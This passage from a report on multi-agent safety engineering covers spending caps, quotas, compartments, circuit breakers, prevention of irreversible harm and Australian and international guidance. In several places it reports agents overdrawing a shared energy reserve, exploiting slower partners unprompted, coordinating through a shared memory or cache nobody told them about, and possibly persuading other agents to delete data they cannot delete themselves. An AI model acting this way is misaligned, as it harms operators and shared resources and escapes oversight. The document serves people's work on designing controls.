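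The price cache failed because it worked only if every price change went through one function, and no contract required the agent that wrote the bulk update to use that function.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents each ran an electricity supply that had a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and all could draw on a shared reserve. Each agent's goal was to maintain its own service. Preserving the reserve was compatible with that goal, but the agents took too much from it and undermined their own supply.

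The agents in such a group could each pass individual safety tests. If a reserve refills by 40 units a day, one agent that takes 30 a day is harmless, but four such agents take 120. A daily limit of 10 units each would protect the reserve even if all four agents took as much as they were allowed.

### Caps, quotas and rate limits

Software can enforce spending limits. If 20 agents can each spend up to $1,000, the fleet can't spend more than $20,000. Enforcing a lower limit for the whole fleet requires a shared count of what the agents have spent. Without one, separate payments can add up to more than the company allows, as they did in Ma and colleagues' customer-service workflow.

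The counter can also fail. Suppose the fleet has a $1,000 cap and has spent $900. Two agents check the total at the same moment, each find that a $100 payment is allowed, and both pay, bringing the total to $1,100. This is a race between a check and an action, like the one that deleted AWS's live address. To prevent it, the software must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step.

For harm that builds up over time, the bound also depends on how quickly someone can stop the fleet. If the fleet can change at most 100 records an hour and the operator can stop it within two hours, it can damage at most 200 records. If nobody notices for 11 days, as in the Hugging Face incident, the same limit allows 26,400. A cap also limits only the quantity it applies to, so a spending limit does not prevent a leak of private data.

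Rate limits can have side effects. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) studied agents playing a form of the prisoner's dilemma with delayed messages. As delays grew, agents began to exploit slower partners without being told to. Very long delays reduced the cycles of exploitation, so cooperation was lowest at intermediate delays. An operator who slows a fleet's messages a little could therefore make the agents cooperate less.

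*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) argues that when attention is limited, each agent's rules for handling incoming messages also affect other agents. For example, if every agent reads only its ten newest messages, a warning may go unread when traffic is heaviest.

A quota is more reliable than asking agents to restrain themselves. Suppose 100 agents share a service with room for 20 at a time. If each independently tries to use it with probability 0.1 in each round, more than 20 will try at once in about one round in 1,200. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that such predictable overload rates depend on the agents choosing independently. Agents that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice, so they overload the service more often. A queue that admits only 20 agents at a time prevents overload in both cases, though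 it must also limit retries.

### Fewer links between agents

An operator can limit cascades by restricting how many agents read each message. If an error misleads each reader with probability 0.1, allowing at most five readers keeps the reproduction number R at or below 0.5.

Suppose that, whatever has already happened, each error triggers at most R others on average, with R below 1. The average cascade then has at most $1/(1-R)$ errors, and

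$$P(\text{at least } n \text{ errors})\le\frac{1}{n(1-R)} .$$

At R = 0.5, the chance of a cascade of at least 100 errors is at most 2%, whether or not the errors are independent. This bound covers both earlier examples with that value of R, the Poisson cascade (2 in 100 billion) and the shared file (0.5%). An operator who doesn't know which kind of fleet they have can rely only on the 2% bound.

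Cutting links between agents slows the spread of corrections as well as errors. It also does not prevent errors that have a shared cause.

### Splitting the fleet into compartments

Compartments are groups of agents that can't affect agents in other groups. Splitting 1,000 agents into ten compartments of 100 reduces the largest local failure from 1,000 agents to 100. The effect on frequency depends on where failures start.

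Suppose the undivided fleet has one coordinator, which fails in 1 run out of 10,000 and stops every agent when it does. Splitting the fleet into ten groups requires ten coordinators. If each is as likely to fail as the original, some group fails in up to 1 run out of 1,000. The average loss stays the same, but each group's failure stops fewer agents.

If failures start with individual agents instead, splitting the fleet doesn't create new starting points, and each failure spreads less far. In the table, the undivided fleet again fails in 1 run out of 10,000.

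| | One group of 1,000 | Ten groups, failures start with coordinators | Ten groups, failures start with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of local failures | 1 in 10,000 | up to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agents lost each time | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Average agents lost per run | 0.1 | up to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agents exposed to a shared flaw | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Compartments don't protect against a shared flaw. A bad model update that reaches all ten groups can still stop 1,000 agents at once. If the ten coordinators fail independently, they all fail together once in $10^{40}$ runs. Without that assumption, the only guarantee is that they all fail together in at most 1 run in 10,000, the same rate as the undivided fleet. How much compartments reduce the risk of the worst loss therefore depends on how much the groups share.

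The size of an outbreak also depends on where it starts. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing a large fleet into $m$ equal segments cuts the size of a major outbreak by a factor of $m$, but only if the outbreak starts in a single place. In the earlier example with R = 1.5, a major outbreak reaches about 58% of the fleet, or 580 of 1,000 agents. With ten segments, it reaches about 58 agents. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every segment can still reach about 580.

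Isolation can fail too. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that coordinate through a memory nobody has told them is shared. One control in its experiments removes only this memory, which helps separate its effect from other influences. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also found one another through a shared cache. An operator who relies on isolation therefore has to look for every file, cache and service that two groups of agents can both change, including those meant for other purposes.

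### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a program that stops all or part of a fleet when a warning measure crosses a set level. In the earlier example of multilevel splitting, 1 run in 1,000 reached 20 failed agents, and 1 run in 100,000 reached 50. A circuit breaker that stopped the fleet at 20 could prevent the disasters, but it would trip about 100 times for every disaster it prevented. That is worthwhile if a disaster does more than 100 times as much harm as a stop.

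The breaker would not help against a sudden failure such as the expired login. It would also do little if stopping the fleet didn't end the harm. When Waymo suspended its service, the cars already stuck stayed where they were. Restarting is also risky, because agents that all resume together can recreate the overload. AWS's engineers avoided this by restarting machines a few at a time.

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results. In the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered after a five-second pause in E-Mini trading. One case can't show that the pause caused the recovery, but it fits the idea that buyers needed time to return.

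China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when a new rule halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in a main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Investors who expected a halt had a reason to sell before trading stopped, so the rule may have sped up the falls it was supposed to slow. Agents that know a shared budget is about to run out might similarly rush to use what is left. This is speculative, but an operator could test it in simulation.

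### Triggered merging and shared forums

Venkatesh and Cui blamed large cascades partly on agents opening new lines of work faster than they merged old ones. They tested a remedy called deficit-triggered integration. For each cascade, a program tracks the number of events $t$ and merges $M$ since the last intervention, and calculates a deficit:

$$\Delta=a\,t^{\beta}-M .$$

Venkatesh and Cui estimated $a$, $\beta$ and the trigger level from earlier runs, setting the trigger level one standard deviation above the average deficit at which cascades had ended. When a cascade's deficit exceeds this level, the agents pause new work, and the system collects the latest claim from each branch. A model combines these into one claim, which goes to the other agents as shared context, and the count restarts.

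Success rates rose by 2% to 12% in relative terms, least for question answering in a chain of agents and most for planning in densely connected fleets. Even the largest gain would raise a success rate of 48%, roughly the average for the main model, only to about 54%. The largest cascades shrank, but the distribution of cascade sizes remained heavy-tailed. Venkatesh and Cui call the method a proof of principle.

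The first term in the formula counts every event in the cascade, although Venkatesh and Cui describe it as pressure from contradictions. The trigger therefore works much like a timer that merges can postpone. It doesn't limit the cascade's size, so an operator who wants a bound would have to add a hard limit on events. Venkatesh and Cui also tried merging at fixed intervals and criticised it for cutting off large cascades too early. An operator who cares more about avoiding disasters than about average performance might prefer that early cutoff.

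There is less evidence about shared forums. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, each group of agents had a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic varied the model and the number of agents but didn't compare groups with and without a forum, so the results don't measure how much the forum helped. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will outperform large numbers working separately. It also found coordination much harder on projects where agents depended on one another's work than in a search for bugs, where an agent that misses a bug doesn't undermine the others' work.

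*DPBench* tests communication more cleanly because it compares different message rules using the same model. One round of messages before the agents acted did not eliminate deadlocks, but three rounds did. Agents probably need one round to discover that their plans clash and more to agree on who will give way. Adding a channel may therefore achieve little unless operators also give agents time to reach an agreement before they act.

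### Only prevention bounds irreversible harm

Most of the measures above reduce harm after something has started to go wrong. Nagaraj and Lee prove that for some irreversible harm this can't be enough. Suppose an irreversible act costs at least $\theta$ and occurs with probability $p$ per run. If neither review nor recovery can affect it, the expected shortfall over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs is at least

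$$\theta\,\min\left(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right),$$

however much the operator spends on the other two. If this exceeds the loss the operator is willing to accept, the only remedy is prevention, which means making the act impossible or cutting the probability that it can occur.

Their illustration also uses invented numbers. The act costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of runs, so the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of runs is at least $29,700, while the operator will accept only $2,500. In its simulation, where most such acts cost well over the minimum, the expected shortfall was about $148,000. The cheapest solution prevented 99% of the dangerous acts, even though prevention cost more per unit than either of the other two controls.

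The result depends heavily on the assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible act. Given this assumption, the conclusion is almost true by definition, since a control that can't affect a loss can't reduce it. The formula is still useful because an operator can apply it before building anything, to identify when a plan that relies on monitoring and backups can't meet its target.

Some reviews do come before the act, such as a person's approval of a payment. If review stops a share $q$ of the irreversible acts, the lower bound is multiplied by $1-q$, so review can partly replace prevention. To lower the bound from $148,000 to $2,500, review would have to miss no more than about 1 act in 59. Two reviewers who each miss 10% would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but they might not meet the target if they tended to miss the same acts.

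Even if imperfect review keeps the rate of catastrophes per session low, there can also be many in a year. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, review could block some catastrophic acts, but even at its best about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions still had one. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 catastrophes, which would still meet a target of at most one in 1,000 sessions because that target allows 1,000 a year.

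The extra irreversible harm that a shared shock causes in a fleet is proportional to $g(1-c)$, where $g$ is the share of agents exposed to the shock and $c$ is the fraction of the resulting acts that prevention stops. Fleet size doesn't appear in the formula. If an operator removes the permission to delete data from 90% of the agents and blocks 90% of dangerous deletions by the rest, only 1% of that extra harm remains. This assumes that agents without the permission can't get others to delete the data for them. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that $g$ is no longer fixed when agents can persuade one another.

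### What official guidance asks for

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned a framework for organisations that use groups of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments into three tiers according to who governs the agents:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment under agreed rules.
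- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

Under the framework, an organisation identifies its tier, chooses suitable controls, decides whether to deploy at all, and keeps governing the system afterwards. The tier determines which bounds are available. A company that runs all its own agents can cap their total spending or switch them all off. In an open environment it can limit only its own agents, so it cannot control the total number of requests or links on which some calculations depend. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify risks that no existing organisation is in a position to control.

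Under international guidance from a 2026 meeting in Singapore, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and examine how errors could build up and spread. Deployers should test how agents behave together, even if each has already passed its own safety evaluation. Both should help design controls for failures that are correlated across a system, and help test separate deployments that share models or tools. Under the same guidance, developers should also build shutdown controls that work outside the agent's own reasoning, with milder options such as slowing or pausing an agent before stopping it completely.

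According to the guidance, Anthropic limits how far agents can delegate and how many can run at once. Such limits can firmly bound the number of agents in a job. If each agent can start at most five others and delegation stops after three levels, one job can involve at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

Neither the Australian framework's summary of what organisations should do nor the international guidance on multi-agent stability includes a target failure rate. The international guidance's advice on stopping agents leaves deployers to choose thresholds that suit their own tolerance for risk. Without a target, an operator can't say whether a bound is good enough, though a single target for every fleet would make little sense because fleets vary so much in the harm they can do.

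An operator can set an acceptable frequency and severity by choosing a point on the exceedance curve. For example, a company might accept a loss of 1,000 units or more once in ten years. At 10,000 fleet-runs a day, that means at most one such loss in 36.5 million runs. Showing this from operating history alone would require about 110 million runs without such a loss, which would take 30 years. The company would therefore have to rely mainly on hard limits that prevent a run from losing 1,000 units, and test whether those limits hold.
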